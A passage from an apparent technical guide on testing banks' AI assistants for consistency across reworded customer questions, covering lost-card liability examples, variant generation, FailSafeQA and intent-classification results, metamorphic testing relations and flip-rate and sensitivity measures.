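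| 8 | Irrelevant addition | I feel so silly because I'd written my PIN on my debit card. It went missing on Monday, I noticed on Wednesday and I told you on Friday. There was a $600 purchase on Thursday that I didn't make. How much am I liable for? | Keep |
| 9 | Shortened paraphrase | My debit card went missing on Monday, March 2, and I notified the bank on Friday, March 6. There was an unauthorized $600 purchase on Thursday. How much am I liable for? | Reject |
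| 10 | Lay wording | Someone took $600 out of my account on Thursday and I told the bank on Friday. How much of that do I lose? | Reject |

Variant 9 reads well but omits the date the customer noticed. Many readers would assume Monday, which leads to $500, but a careful assistant would ask. Variant 10 doesn't mention a lost card. According to the CFPB, the $50 and $500 levels don't apply if the thief took the money without a card or another access device. A customer who reports such a transfer within 60 days of the statement owes nothing. An assistant could therefore have good reason to answer $50 to the seed, $500 to variant 9 and $0 to variant 10. The tester can still use both rejected questions as new seeds with their own reference answers.

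Variant 8 adds that the customer wrote the PIN on the card, which doesn't change the correct answer. The CFPB states that a customer's negligence can't increase their liability under Regulation E, and it gives this example. The variant is a good test because writing a PIN on a card seems careless enough to affect the answer. Adding "I was in the hospital" to a similar question about a late report would be risky, because the bank has to extend the time limits for customers with extenuating circumstances.

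Other seeds about the same rule need different lists of facts. In one of Benton's examples, the bank sends a statement on January 30 that shows two unauthorized transfers, the thief takes another $400 on April 10, and the customer reports the theft on April 11. The customer owes $900. Every variant of this seed has to keep the statement date.

### Where the variants come from

Banks can get variants from customers' messages, from their staff, from software that follows rules, or from a language model.

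| Source | Realism | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer logs | High, with real slang, mistakes and mixed languages, but few examples of rare questions | Moderate: someone has to remove personal details and match each message to a seed | Highest risk |
| Staff | Fairly high if they talk to customers every day, though they know the correct terms | High per variant | Low if they invent the details |
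| Rules | Good for typos, capital letters and word order, but no new phrasing | Very low | Low if the seeds contain no customer data |
| Language model | Varied phrasing, often tidier than customers' own | Low to produce, higher to check | Low with invented details, higher if the prompts contain real messages |

To train the part of Ryt Bank's assistant that sorts requests, Chua and colleagues used about 100,000 anonymised examples of the language Malaysians use with their banks, including typos, informal phrasing and mixed languages. One example is "tsfr 200 to bank acc". But they tested the assistant on 2,000 conversations that a language model drafted and experts then reviewed and corrected. One published test case begins "Transfer RM1000 to John's account at Bank ABC". If most of the cases are as tidy as that one, they are probably easier than the messages customers send.

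Which source a bank can use often depends on privacy. Bogachov and colleagues used public banking queries because the company they worked with, which makes a chatbot for industrial purchasing, couldn't share real customer conversations for legal and contractual reasons. Ryt Bank's assistant discards customers' messages at the end of each session, which protects customers but leaves less material for a test set. A reasonable compromise is to identify customers' writing habits, such as common abbreviations and missing words, in a small, anonymised sample of messages, and then use rules or a language model to reproduce those habits in questions with invented names and amounts.

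### Checking variants and keeping records

A study of computer networks offers a good model for checking variants in large numbers. Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026), in *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, tested whether small language models could turn operators' requests, such as running a service on the machine with the most storage, into precise settings. They rewrote 716 requests in three forms:

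- a wrapped version, with task-related sentences before and after the request
- a restructured version, with new wording, a different order and a sentence of background
- a noisy list, usually with three to five typos and abbreviations such as "pls".

A language model wrote the 2,148 variants. Automatic tests then checked that each variant kept the original's numbers, units, names and words such as "highest", and that the added sentences contained no digits. A person also reviewed all three versions of 100 requests and judged that 95% of them kept the original's correct answer. If the rest of the set is similar, around 100 variants don't, despite the automatic tests.

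A bank could apply the same kind of test to the lost-card question by searching each variant for "debit card", "Wednesday", "Friday" and "600". This would catch variants 9 and 10. It would also flag good variants that use "wed", "viernes" or "six hundred", so the software needs a list of equivalents.

Searching a variant for the original's words and numbers doesn't show whether they still refer to the right events. In an example from the CFPB, a customer learns of a theft on Monday and reports it on Friday. The customer owes $500 if the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, but $150 if the two amounts are swapped. Both versions contain the same days and amounts, so to catch the swap, the bank needs a human reader or software that calculates the liability from each variant's facts.

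The network study also gives testers a reason to include requests that the assistant should decline or ask about. Of the 716 requests, 195 were ambiguous, contradictory, malformed or impossible to meet, and their variants kept these defects. Rewording made the models less likely to reject such requests in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt that the researchers tried, by up to 18.8 percentage points. Polite sentences made the broken requests look normal. Likewise, if a customer tells a bank's assistant to "send the money today" without naming a recipient, the assistant should ask who the recipient is, even if the message includes friendly background.

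Near-duplicates give one phrasing too much weight. A language model asked for ten paraphrases may well produce six that differ as little as "What do I owe?" and "How much do I owe?" If the assistant's answer flips on those six and on none of the others, the flip rate is 60%. Counting the six as one phrasing lowers it to one in five, or 20%. Software can find likely duplicates by ignoring capital letters and punctuation and measuring how many words two variants share in the same order. It should compare misspelled variants only with each other, because nearly all of them closely resemble their seed.

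For each variant, the tester should record its seed, the type of change, the source, the reviewer, and the version of the law and product terms behind the reference answer. If the law or the terms change, the bank can find the questions that need a new answer. For random typos, the record should include the number the software needs to generate the same typos again. If a language model wrote the variant, the record should also include the model's name and version, because a model may handle wording from its own family more easily. Kamble and colleagues used one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models to write their queries and then tested two smaller Llama 3.1 models on them.

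### FailSafeQA and its results

FailSafeQA applied several of these changes to questions about companies' annual reports. Kamble and colleagues used reports that US companies filed in 1998, 1999, 2017 and 2018, and shortened each to at most 25,000 tokens. A language model wrote questions and answers about them, and filtering left 220 examples. Of these, 83% were requests for information and 17% were requests for a longer piece of writing, such as a blog post.

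Each example came with three altered queries. For the misspelled query, the researchers used four kinds of error. In 31.7% of cases they split a compound word, such as "newspaper" into "news paper", and in 25.5% they wrongly divided or joined words, such as writing "a cat" as "acat". Another 19.6% came from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, and the rest were the similar-looking words described earlier. For the incomplete query, a language model shortened the question to resemble a web search, and the researchers picked the most effective results by hand. For the lay-worded query, the model removed technical terms.

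In another version, the researchers kept the query unchanged but introduced errors into the document like those software makes when it reads a scanned page. An LLM judge rated every answer from 1 to 6, and a rating of 4 or more counted as acceptable. The table gives the share of acceptable answers for six of the 24 models. The last column counts a question only if the model answered all five versions acceptably.

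| Model | Original | Misspelled | Incomplete | Lay wording | Scanned document | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Palmyra-Fin-128k | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| o1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

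Lay wording lowered scores more than misspelling did for 21 of the 24 models. On average, scores fell by about 1 percentage point on misspelled queries, 2 on incomplete queries and 4 on lay-worded queries. These differences are small, since one question counts for almost half a point, and three models scored slightly higher on misspelled queries than on the originals, probably by chance. The loss from lay wording is more consistent across models, but part of it may come from the test itself. Some lay versions may have changed the question, as replacing "revenue" with "make more money" can.

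Scanning errors lowered the average score by 7 points, more than any change to the query, so the last column is a poor measure of how well a model handles customers' wording. o3-mini had the best joint score, 0.90, which equals its score on scanned documents alone. If the test had covered only the original and the three altered queries, its joint score would have been between 0.90 and 0.95. GPT-4o's joint score of 0.85 is well below its score on any single version, so it must have failed on different questions in different versions.

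Kamble and colleagues also checked whether models refused to answer when the document was missing or irrelevant. o3-mini made up information in 41% of these cases. Palmyra-Fin did best, responding properly in 80%. They combined this result with the joint score in a formula that gives more weight to refusing, and Palmyra-Fin came first with 0.81, followed by Qwen2.5-32B with 0.80. With equal weights, Qwen2.5-32B would lead by 0.82 to 0.81, based on the published figures.

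The researchers who chose the weights work for Writer, the company that sells Palmyra-Fin. Writer highlighted the model's "most balanced performance" when it announced the benchmark in *Expecting the unexpected* (2025). There are good arguments for weighting refusals heavily in finance, and the paper discloses the model's weaknesses, but a buyer shouldn't treat the ranking as independent. The ranking is also out of date, because all 24 models date from early 2025 or before and several generations have replaced them since.

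### Noisy queries and intent classification

Before an assistant answers a question, it often has to classify the request, for example as a lost card or a failed payment. This step, called intent classification, is easier to score than a written answer because each query has one correct category. A mistake can send the customer to the wrong procedure.

The best-known banking dataset for this task is BANKING77, which contains 13,083 customer queries in 77 categories. Capable models do well on clean queries. In *RuleChef* (2026), the model Kimi-K2 got more than 98% right on 200 queries from 25 of the categories. Without training for the task, none of the 41 small models that Ganesh and colleagues tested scored above 80% when choosing among all 77 categories.

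Bogachov and colleagues trained a small Llama model on BANKING77 and tested it on clean queries and on queries with conversational noise. They tried nine ways of turning the model's internal state into a category and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many of a category's queries the model finds with how often it is right when it chooses that category. The method that did best on noisy queries scored 90.7 on clean queries and 90.3 on noisy ones. The standard method fell from 88.8 to 87.7. These small losses are encouraging, but the training data also contained noise, in a different style, so a model trained only on clean queries might do worse.

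Ganesh and colleagues measured the effect of typing noise on models that had received no such training. They used 500 requests from MASSIVE, a dataset of commands to voice assistants, and focused on the 28 models that got at least 30% of the clean requests right. Typos did by far the most damage, lowering accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Swapping neighbouring words lowered it by 2.2 points on average.

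Changing everything to lower case had no effect on any of the models, probably because it left the text as it was. Brom and Weigang, who also used the MASSIVE dataset, report that it is already in lower case. The researchers instead conclude that lower case isn't a problem for this task. Testers can catch changes that do nothing by counting how many queries each one alters.

High accuracy on clean requests didn't protect models from typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best clean score, 71.8%, but typos lowered it by 11.7 points to about 60%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 62.4% and lost about a ninth as much, ending at about 61%. A bank that compared only their clean scores would have expected a 9-point advantage from Qwen2-7B-Instruct that it wouldn't get on requests with typos.

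The researchers point out that this result comes from a single random set of typos. Another set would change different words and could reorder models with similar losses. The gap between these two models is about 52 of the 500 requests, which is probably too large to be explained by the choice of typos alone. Repeating the test with several sets of typos would settle the question with little extra work.

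Brom and Weigang found a similar reversal with two other models, which choose from a list of options and give each a probability. Laya, an open model they trained for the task, got 97.3% of clean English requests right, compared with 96.1% for Jev, a commercial model. When they added typos to 20% of the words, swapped some neighbouring words and removed punctuation, Laya fell to 91.6% and Jev only to 94.3%.

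Noise can also undermine the confidence thresholds that a bank may use as a safeguard, letting a classifier act alone only above the threshold and passing all other queries to staff. Brom and Weigang repeatedly set thresholds on samples of clean requests, aiming for at least 95% accuracy among the decisions the model made alone. Both models met the target on clean English requests. On requests with typos in 10% of the words and the other changes, Laya missed it with 97% of the thresholds and Jev with 75%. Overall accuracy fell by only a few points, but both models made many of the new errors with high confidence.

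The researchers also searched 200 Portuguese requests for the most damaging typo in each. A single typo changed Laya's decision in 27.5% of them. In an English example, "open temprature" made the model play music instead of checking the weather. The model's median confidence in the decisions that changed had been 99.99% before the typos. The 27.5% figure overstates how often customers would run into the problem, because a deliberate search finds far more failures than ordinary typing would. But a customer could easily make many of these typos, and the model's confidence did not indicate which decisions were vulnerable.

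When Brom and Weigang altered half of Laya's training requests at random, its accuracy on noisy requests rose by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 in English, with no measurable loss on clean text. A bank that trains its classifier this way should test it with different seed questions and a different style of noise. Otherwise, the test may only show that the classifier can handle mistakes it has already seen.

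## Testing consistency without knowing the right answer

The lost-card question has a right answer because a regulation sets the customer's liability, but finding that answer required reading the rule, counting business days and stating several assumptions. A bank that wants to test 10,000 questions can't easily do this for each one. Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any way to tell whether an output is correct, such as a list of reference answers, an expert or a second program. Often testers don't have one, or it isn't practical to use it on every test.

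Metamorphic testing can find faults in a program without knowing the right answer, by comparing the program's outputs with each other. Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced it for ordinary software in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program returns 34 miles one way and 31 the other, it has a fault, even if the tester doesn't know the true distance. This check doesn't work for networks with one-way links, where the two distances can differ.

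### From a seed question to a verdict

A rule like the one about the two distances is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an implication:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Here *f* is the program, x₁ to xₙ are its inputs, R_i is a relation between the inputs, and R_o is a relation between the outputs. For a reworded question, R_i is "the second question is a paraphrase of the first" and R_o is "the two answers have the same substance". The program violates the relation if its inputs satisfy R_i but its outputs don't satisfy R_o.

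Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies that Chen co-wrote, divide the process into four steps. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, describe software that automates these steps, and they give an example of a real failure by the model GPT-4o:

1. The tester chooses a seed question. In this case, the model receives the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and a question about which geological features glaciers form. Its instructions are to use only the supplied sentence and to write "unknown" if it can't answer.
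2. The software creates a variant by adding random spaces to the text.
3. It runs the model on both versions. GPT-4o answers "unknown" to the seed and "cirque" to the variant.
4. It checks the relation, which requires the same answer to both. The answers differ, so the model has violated the relation.

Glaciers do carve cirques, but the supplied sentence doesn't mention this, so "unknown" is the right answer under the instructions. The software could detect the failure without determining the right answer.

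If the relation holds for the two inputs, a violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, because two correct answers would satisfy R_o. It doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong. For example, if early repayment is free and an assistant quotes a 1% charge to one customer and 2% to another, both quotes are wrong.

A pass proves much less than a failure, since an assistant can be consistently wrong. *JevBench* (2026), a set of metamorphic tests for models that give probabilities, treats agreement between answers as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be trustworthy.

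When an assistant can take actions as well as answer questions, comparing its replies may be the wrong way to test consistency. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) instead compares the final state of the system, such as whether the same meeting is in the calendar. A bank could similarly check whether two wordings of a payment request send the same amount to the same payee, even if the assistant's confirmations are worded differently.

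### Answers that should stay the same and answers that should change

An invariance relation requires the answer to stay the same, while a directional relation requires it to change or move in a stated direction. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built both into CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. They tried it on commercial services that rate text as positive or negative.

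One invariance test replaced a place name in tweets to airlines, for example "Cuba" with "Canada". This shouldn't affect the sentiment, but Google's service changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases. A directional test added an insult such as "You are lame", which shouldn't make a tweet more positive. Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases, compared with 5.0% for Amazon's service and 0.8% for Microsoft's. These services date from 2019 and 2020, so the figures are only of historical interest. But the method doesn't require labelled tweets, so it is easy to repeat on new models.

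Test designers can easily require the wrong change in output. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) writes both kinds of relation as g(P(x)) = P(f(x)), where P is the model, *f* changes the input, and *g* is the change expected in the output. The relation is an invariance if *g* leaves the output alone and a reversal if *g* swaps yes and no. The paper's example of a reversal changes "common" to "not uncommon" in a question about finding a penguin in Miami. But the two terms mean roughly the same thing, so the right answer is no both times, and a correct model would fail the test.

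### A precedent in tax software

Tax software raises the same difficulty as a bank's assistant. Working out one person's correct tax takes an expert, and privacy rules make it hard to obtain real returns. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, worked with legal and tax experts to write 16 relations from US tax guidance. They based their approach on the legal principle that similar cases should get similar rulings. One relation compares two taxpayers, *x* and *y*, who differ only in age:

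(x ≡_age y) ∧ (x.age ≥ y.age) ⇒ F(x) ≥ F(y)

F is the refund, with a negative value for tax still owed, so F must be at least as high for the older taxpayer as for the younger one. The tester doesn't need to know either refund in advance.

The researchers used these relations to test OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, with tens of thousands of invented taxpayers. One relation concerned the earned income tax credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes. For 2020, married people who filed separately weren't eligible, so claiming the credit should not have changed their refund. In most tests of the 2020 version it did, because the program didn't check eligibility. The law changed for 2021 to let such people claim, which made the old relation wrong and the program's behaviour correct without anyone fixing it. A bank therefore has to date its relations and review them when the law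 or its own terms change, as it does with reference answers.

Researchers have since tried to make such relations easier to write and harder to satisfy by accident. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024) states them in ordinary language. One example is that someone filing jointly with a disabled spouse must get benefits similar to or higher than those of an otherwise similar person whose spouse isn't disabled. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) compares rates of change across several taxpayers.

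Checking rates of change can catch errors that a simpler relation misses. Suppose the law taxes income at 10% up to a threshold and 20% above it, but a program charges 10% on everything. The program still satisfies the relation "a higher income means at least as much tax". A stricter relation requires an extra $1,000 of income to add more tax above the threshold than below it. The program fails this test because it adds $100 in both cases.

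### Eight relations for a bank's assistant

The table below lists four invariance relations and then four directional ones. Each stops holding under some condition, which the bank should write down with the relation.

| Change to the question | Example | What must hold | When it stops holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "What happens if I miss a card payment?" becomes "What happens if I skip a card payment?" | Same answer | The new wording covers a different event. "If I pay late" could mean one day late, which the terms may treat more leniently. |
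| Reordered facts | The customer gives their debts before their income instead of after it. | Same answer | The order shows what happened first, as in "I moved abroad and opened an account". |
| Equivalent currency units | "$2,500" becomes "2.5 thousand dollars". | Same answer | The conversion needs an exchange rate or rounding, which could move the amount across a limit. |
| Irrelevant detail | The customer adds that they are writing from a bus. | Same answer | The detail affects the terms. "I'm a student" may qualify the customer for a free account. |
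| Reversed yes-or-no question | "Is this transfer free?" becomes "Will I pay for this transfer?" | Yes and no swap | The right answer is "it depends", or the assistant lacks the facts. |
| Higher debt | Monthly debt payments rise from $300 to $900, with all else equal. | Eligibility for a loan doesn't improve | The product is for people in debt, such as a consolidation loan with a minimum balance. |
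| Later report | The customer reports a lost debit card on Monday instead of the previous Friday. | Liability doesn't fall | The customer gives a reason, such as a hospital stay, that extends the time limit. |
| Longer loan | The term rises from three years to five, with the same amount and interest rate. | Total interest rises | The loan is interest-free. |

Credit-risk modelling supports the relation about debt. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) tests credit models that must obey such rules, including the rule that a company's risk of bankruptcy rises with its ratio of liabilities to assets.

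A similar rule about income is less reliable. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that a higher income usually improves creditworthiness, but an exceptionally high one may go with volatile self-employment or irregular cash flow. A lender could then legitimately treat the higher earner as riskier. This objection mostly disappears if the test question states that both applicants have the same stable job.

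Testers should decide whether a relation applies before they see any answers, because deciding afterwards may tempt them to explain failures away. *JevBench* makes this a formal rule, under which whether a relation applies depends only on the case and never on the model's outputs. Every model therefore faces the same tests, which also keeps the scores comparable.

### Half a million tests of three models

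The 2025 study by Cho and colleagues provides the broadest evidence on how well metamorphic testing works for language models. They searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations, most of which require the answer to stay the same when the input changes. They implemented 36 of them for four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one statement follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two people or things. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2, an open model, using 1,000 examples for each task.

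The failure rate, the share of tests in which the outputs violated the relation, averaged 18%. It was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. It varied more by task than by model, from 12% for answering questions to 32% for naming relationships. For individual relations, it ranged from 0% to 80%. All three models are now several generations old, so these rates don't describe current systems, but the study's findings about the method are more lasting.

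One of the 36 relations left the input unchanged and required the same output, yet the models failed it in 10% of tests. They also failed 10% of tests that changed the capital letters in a question, 17% of those that used paraphrases and 21% of those that imitated keyboard slips. Random variation may therefore account for as much as half of the failures on paraphrases and all of those on capital letters. The comparison is rough because the tests with unchanged input gave more weight to the two tasks with the highest failure rates.

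The researchers also reran the 99,099 tests that had failed, for a total of ten runs each. Only 28% failed every time, while 38% failed in five runs or fewer. The researchers concluded that random variation wasn't a major concern. A bank should probably be more cautious, since a test that fails in half its runs or fewer is weak evidence that wording affects the model's output.

The researchers read more than 900 reported violations and judged 62% of them genuine. The other 38% were false alarms, most often because the test changed the input too much or too little. In one case, the software misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile.

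Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The software treated two free-text answers as equivalent if their embedding similarity was at least 0.8. This rule sometimes failed to match "unknown" with other ways of saying that the model couldn't answer, which caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. It also counted "son" and "successor" as contradictory descriptions of how Charles II was related to Charles I, though both are right. Because embeddings handle numbers poorly, it could also miss a real contradiction between "a 1% charge" and "a 2% charge".

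Filtering the variants reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) kept a variant only if it passed a two-way entailment check and read about as naturally as the original. Human annotators mostly agreed with the variants this filter accepted. But the paper's illustrative examples include "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" as a variant of "a fresh perspective", which most readers would consider a change of opinion.

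Cho and colleagues had reference answers for their seeds, so they could also check what a pass was worth:

| | Answer to the seed was right | Answer to the seed was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model passed the metamorphic test | 53% | 27% |
| Model failed the metamorphic test | 11% | 10% |

The shares are of all tests and add up to 101% because of rounding. About a third of the passes (27 out of 80) involved a wrong answer to the seed. Some of those answers were probably acceptable but differed from the reference, especially in the relationship-naming task. On question answering alone, about a quarter of the passes involved a wrong answer to the seed.

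The 11% is the best argument for the method. In these tests, the model answered the seed correctly, but its answer to the variant violated the relation. After allowing for false alarms, many of these were real faults that an ordinary accuracy test on the seeds would have missed. The researchers suggest using metamorphic tests to find suspicious cases with little effort, then having people write reference answers for them.

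### Reworded problems for reasoning agents

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as reasoning agents, which work through a problem in several steps, on 19 problems in subjects from physics to economics. It presented each problem in eight ways: unchanged, paraphrased, with its facts reordered, expanded, shortened, in an academic setting, in a business setting, and with a contrasting scenario or common misconception added. The abstract describes all eight as preserving the meaning, but the main text treats the unchanged problem as a baseline and the added contrast as a control that can alter the meaning, which leaves six ordinary rewordings.

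The share of stable responses ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers used embeddings to score how similar each full solution was to a reference solution, and called a response stable if rewording moved this score by less than 0.05. The figures therefore don't show how often the final answer changed, since two solutions with the same working but different final numbers could easily count as stable, while two correct solutions in different styles might not. Each model also solved each version only once, with random sampling, so the results mix the effect of wording with chance. A limit of 1,024 tokens may have cut off some longer solutions.

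De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust, but their stability figures support this in only one of the three model families with two sizes. In the Qwen3 family, the larger model was stable in 69.7% of cases and the smaller one in 79.6%. The larger model was more stable in the other two families, at 67.1% versus 50.7% for Hermes and 64.5% versus 27.0% for gpt-oss.

The differences between the types of change are more useful to a bank. Placing a problem in a business or academic setting barely changed the typical score, whereas adding a contrast lowered every model's average, by between 0.09 and 0.45. Customers often add contrasts too, as in "My last bank charged 2% for this. Do you?" The result is a reason to include such questions in a test set, though it comes from only 19 problems.

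### Systems that never change their answer

A chatbot that replied "Please check your agreement" to every question would get a perfect score on invariance tests. If f(q) = c for every question *q*, then f(q) = f(q′) for every pair of questions, so the system satisfies every invariance relation.

*Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (Cioboata and Bildea, 2026) shows a milder version of this problem in a real financial model, FinBERT. FinBERT is a small language model from 2019 that labels financial text as positive, negative or neutral. The study started with 657 sentences from news and social media. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, selected the 317 that named a company or similar entity and gave a figure for its performance. Gemini then replaced the key financial term with its opposite, such as "profit" with "loss" or "revenue" with "cost", and left the names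 and numbers alone. The test uses a directional relation, because the label should change when the financial meaning reverses.

FinBERT kept the same label for 288 of the 317 sentences, or 90.9%. It labelled a headline about a company's earnings dropping 16% as negative, and gave the same label when the company's losses dropped 16%. It labelled rises in both operating profit and operating cost as positive. Its label did change when a growing operating profit became a growing operating loss. The researchers suggest that FinBERT relies on words such as "rose" and "dropped" without properly taking into account what rose or dropped. A tester who used only invariance relations could have mistaken this insensitivity for robustness.

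The 90.9% probably overstates the error rate, because the study counts every unchanged label as a mistake, even when the replacement doesn't reverse the sentence's meaning. For example, a company's costs can rise because it is selling more. Four of the original sentences were also neutral, so they had no opposite. The label stayed the same more often for negative sentences (94 of 100) than for positive ones (191 of 213), contrary to the paper's claim that the replacements were most effective on positive sentences. FinBERT has only 110 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models that now answer customers' questions.

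Directional relations detect a system that ignores changes in its input only if they require the answer to change. A lender that refuses everyone satisfies "higher debt must not improve eligibility", and a system that always answers "$50" satisfies "a later report must not reduce liability". Reversing a yes-or-no question or lengthening a loan is a stronger test because a system that repeats its first answer fails.

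A bank can often turn a weak relation into a strong one by choosing a change that crosses a legal threshold. In the lost-card question, for example, changing the day the customer noticed the loss from Wednesday to Monday puts the purchase after the two-business-day limit. The customer's liability must then rise if the bank can show that a prompt report would have prevented the purchase. An assistant that gives the same figure for both versions is wrong about at least one of them, even if it repeats that figure for every paraphrase.

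## Measuring how often answers change

Each metamorphic test produces a pass or fail result for one pair of answers. A bank that runs thousands of these tests has to summarize the results in a few figures, and the same assistant can look reliable or unreliable depending on which figures the bank chooses.

### Four questions in five wordings

Suppose a tester asks a bank's assistant four yes-or-no questions, each in its original wording (the seed) and in four variants. The table shows invented results. Where a variant reverses the question, the table shows the answer to the seed that the reply implies.

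| Seed question | Right answer | Seed | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I repay my loan early? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can I freeze my card in the app? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can I cancel a transfer after it arrives? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can I open a joint account online? | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

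The assistant got 13 of the 20 answers right, or 65%. Four other measures describe how its answers vary. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of seed questions and *m* is the number of variants of each. The answer to seed question *i* is aᵢ₀, and the answer to its variant *j* is aᵢⱼ. The function d(a, b) is 1 if answers a and b differ in substance and 0 otherwise, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if aᵢⱼ is acceptable and 0 otherwise.

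| Measure | Formula | What it tells the bank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Σᵢ Σⱼ d(aᵢⱼ, aᵢ₀) / nm | How often rewording the seed changes the answer | 5/16 = 31% |
| Pairwise disagreement | Σᵢ Σ d(aᵢⱼ, aᵢₖ) over all pairs j < k, divided by nm(m + 1)/2 | How often two customers with different wordings get different answers | 8/40 = 20% |
| Share of questions with any flip | Σᵢ maxⱼ d(aᵢⱼ, aᵢ₀) / n | How many questions have a wording that changes the answer | 2/4 = 50% |
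| Worst-case score | Σᵢ minⱼ sᵢⱼ / n | How many questions the assistant answers acceptably in every wording | 1/4 = 25% |

Pairwise disagreement and the worst-case score treat the seed as one more wording, so each question has five wordings and ten pairs.

For both the card question and the joint-account question, four answers agree and one differs, so the two questions add equally to pairwise disagreement. But the card question adds one flip and the joint-account question adds four, because its differing answer came from the seed wording. The flip rate therefore depends heavily on which wording the tester starts from. The transfer question adds no flips, although all five answers to it are wrong. Of the four measures, it counts against the assistant only in the worst-case score.

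These formulas also treat every wording as equally common. If 40% of customers use variant 2 to ask the card question, 40% get the wrong answer, not 20%. A bank that knows roughly how often customers use each type of wording can weight the variants accordingly.

The share of questions with any flip depends on how many variants the tester tries. If each of *m* variants has a probability *p* of producing a flip, and the variants are independent, the share is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With a 3% chance per variant, 5 variants give 14%, 20 variants give 46% and 100 variants give 95%. Real variants are rarely independent, since similar wordings tend to fail together. With 20 variants and a 3% flip rate, the share could be from 3%, if the same few questions flip under every variant, to 60%, if no question flips more than once. The worst-case score, which FailSafeQA used for its joint results, also tends to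 fall as testers add variants. An assistant that scores 0.90 over 5 wordings may therefore be less reliable than one that scores 0.80 over 20.

### Sensitivity and consistency

Researchers have proposed several other measures. One is the variation ratio, the share of answers that differ from the most common one. For the card question above, the ratio is one in five. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study that used this measure.

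Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures for tasks in which a model chooses one of *C* possible answers. Both start from p(y | x), the average probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x* across all the rewordings. If each wording gets a single answer, this is simply the share of wordings that got *y*. Sensitivity is the normalized entropy of these shares:

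S(x) = −Σ_y p(y | x) ln p(y | x) / ln C

Sensitivity is 0 if every wording gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all the options. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer to calculate it. Sensitivity rises quickly with the first few differing answers. One differing answer in thirty would give the card question a sensitivity of 0.21, and one in five gives it 0.72, so a sensitivity of 0.72 doesn't mean that 72% of the answers changed.

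Consistency compares two different questions, *x* and *x′*, that have the same right answer:

Consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ_y |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

The loan and card questions should both get a yes. The assistant answered yes to the loan question in 100% of wordings and to the card question in 80%, so their consistency is 0.8. The transfer and joint-account questions should both get a no, but the assistant answered yes to the transfer question in 100% of wordings and to the joint-account question in 20%, so their consistency is 0.2. According to Errica and colleagues, high consistency with some sensitivity suggests that rewording causes similar mistakes on all questions of a type, which better instructions may fix. Low consistency may mean that the problem is in the model itself.

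The name "consistency" can mislead, because a model that picked its answers at random would have a consistency near 1 as well as a sensitivity near 1. Its consistency would be high because its answers to every question would be spread in the same way. A model that always said yes would also have a consistency of 1, but its sensitivity would be 0. In the experiments, the correlation between the two measures was −0.03 after the researchers excluded cases with very low sensitivity, so neither measure can replace the other.

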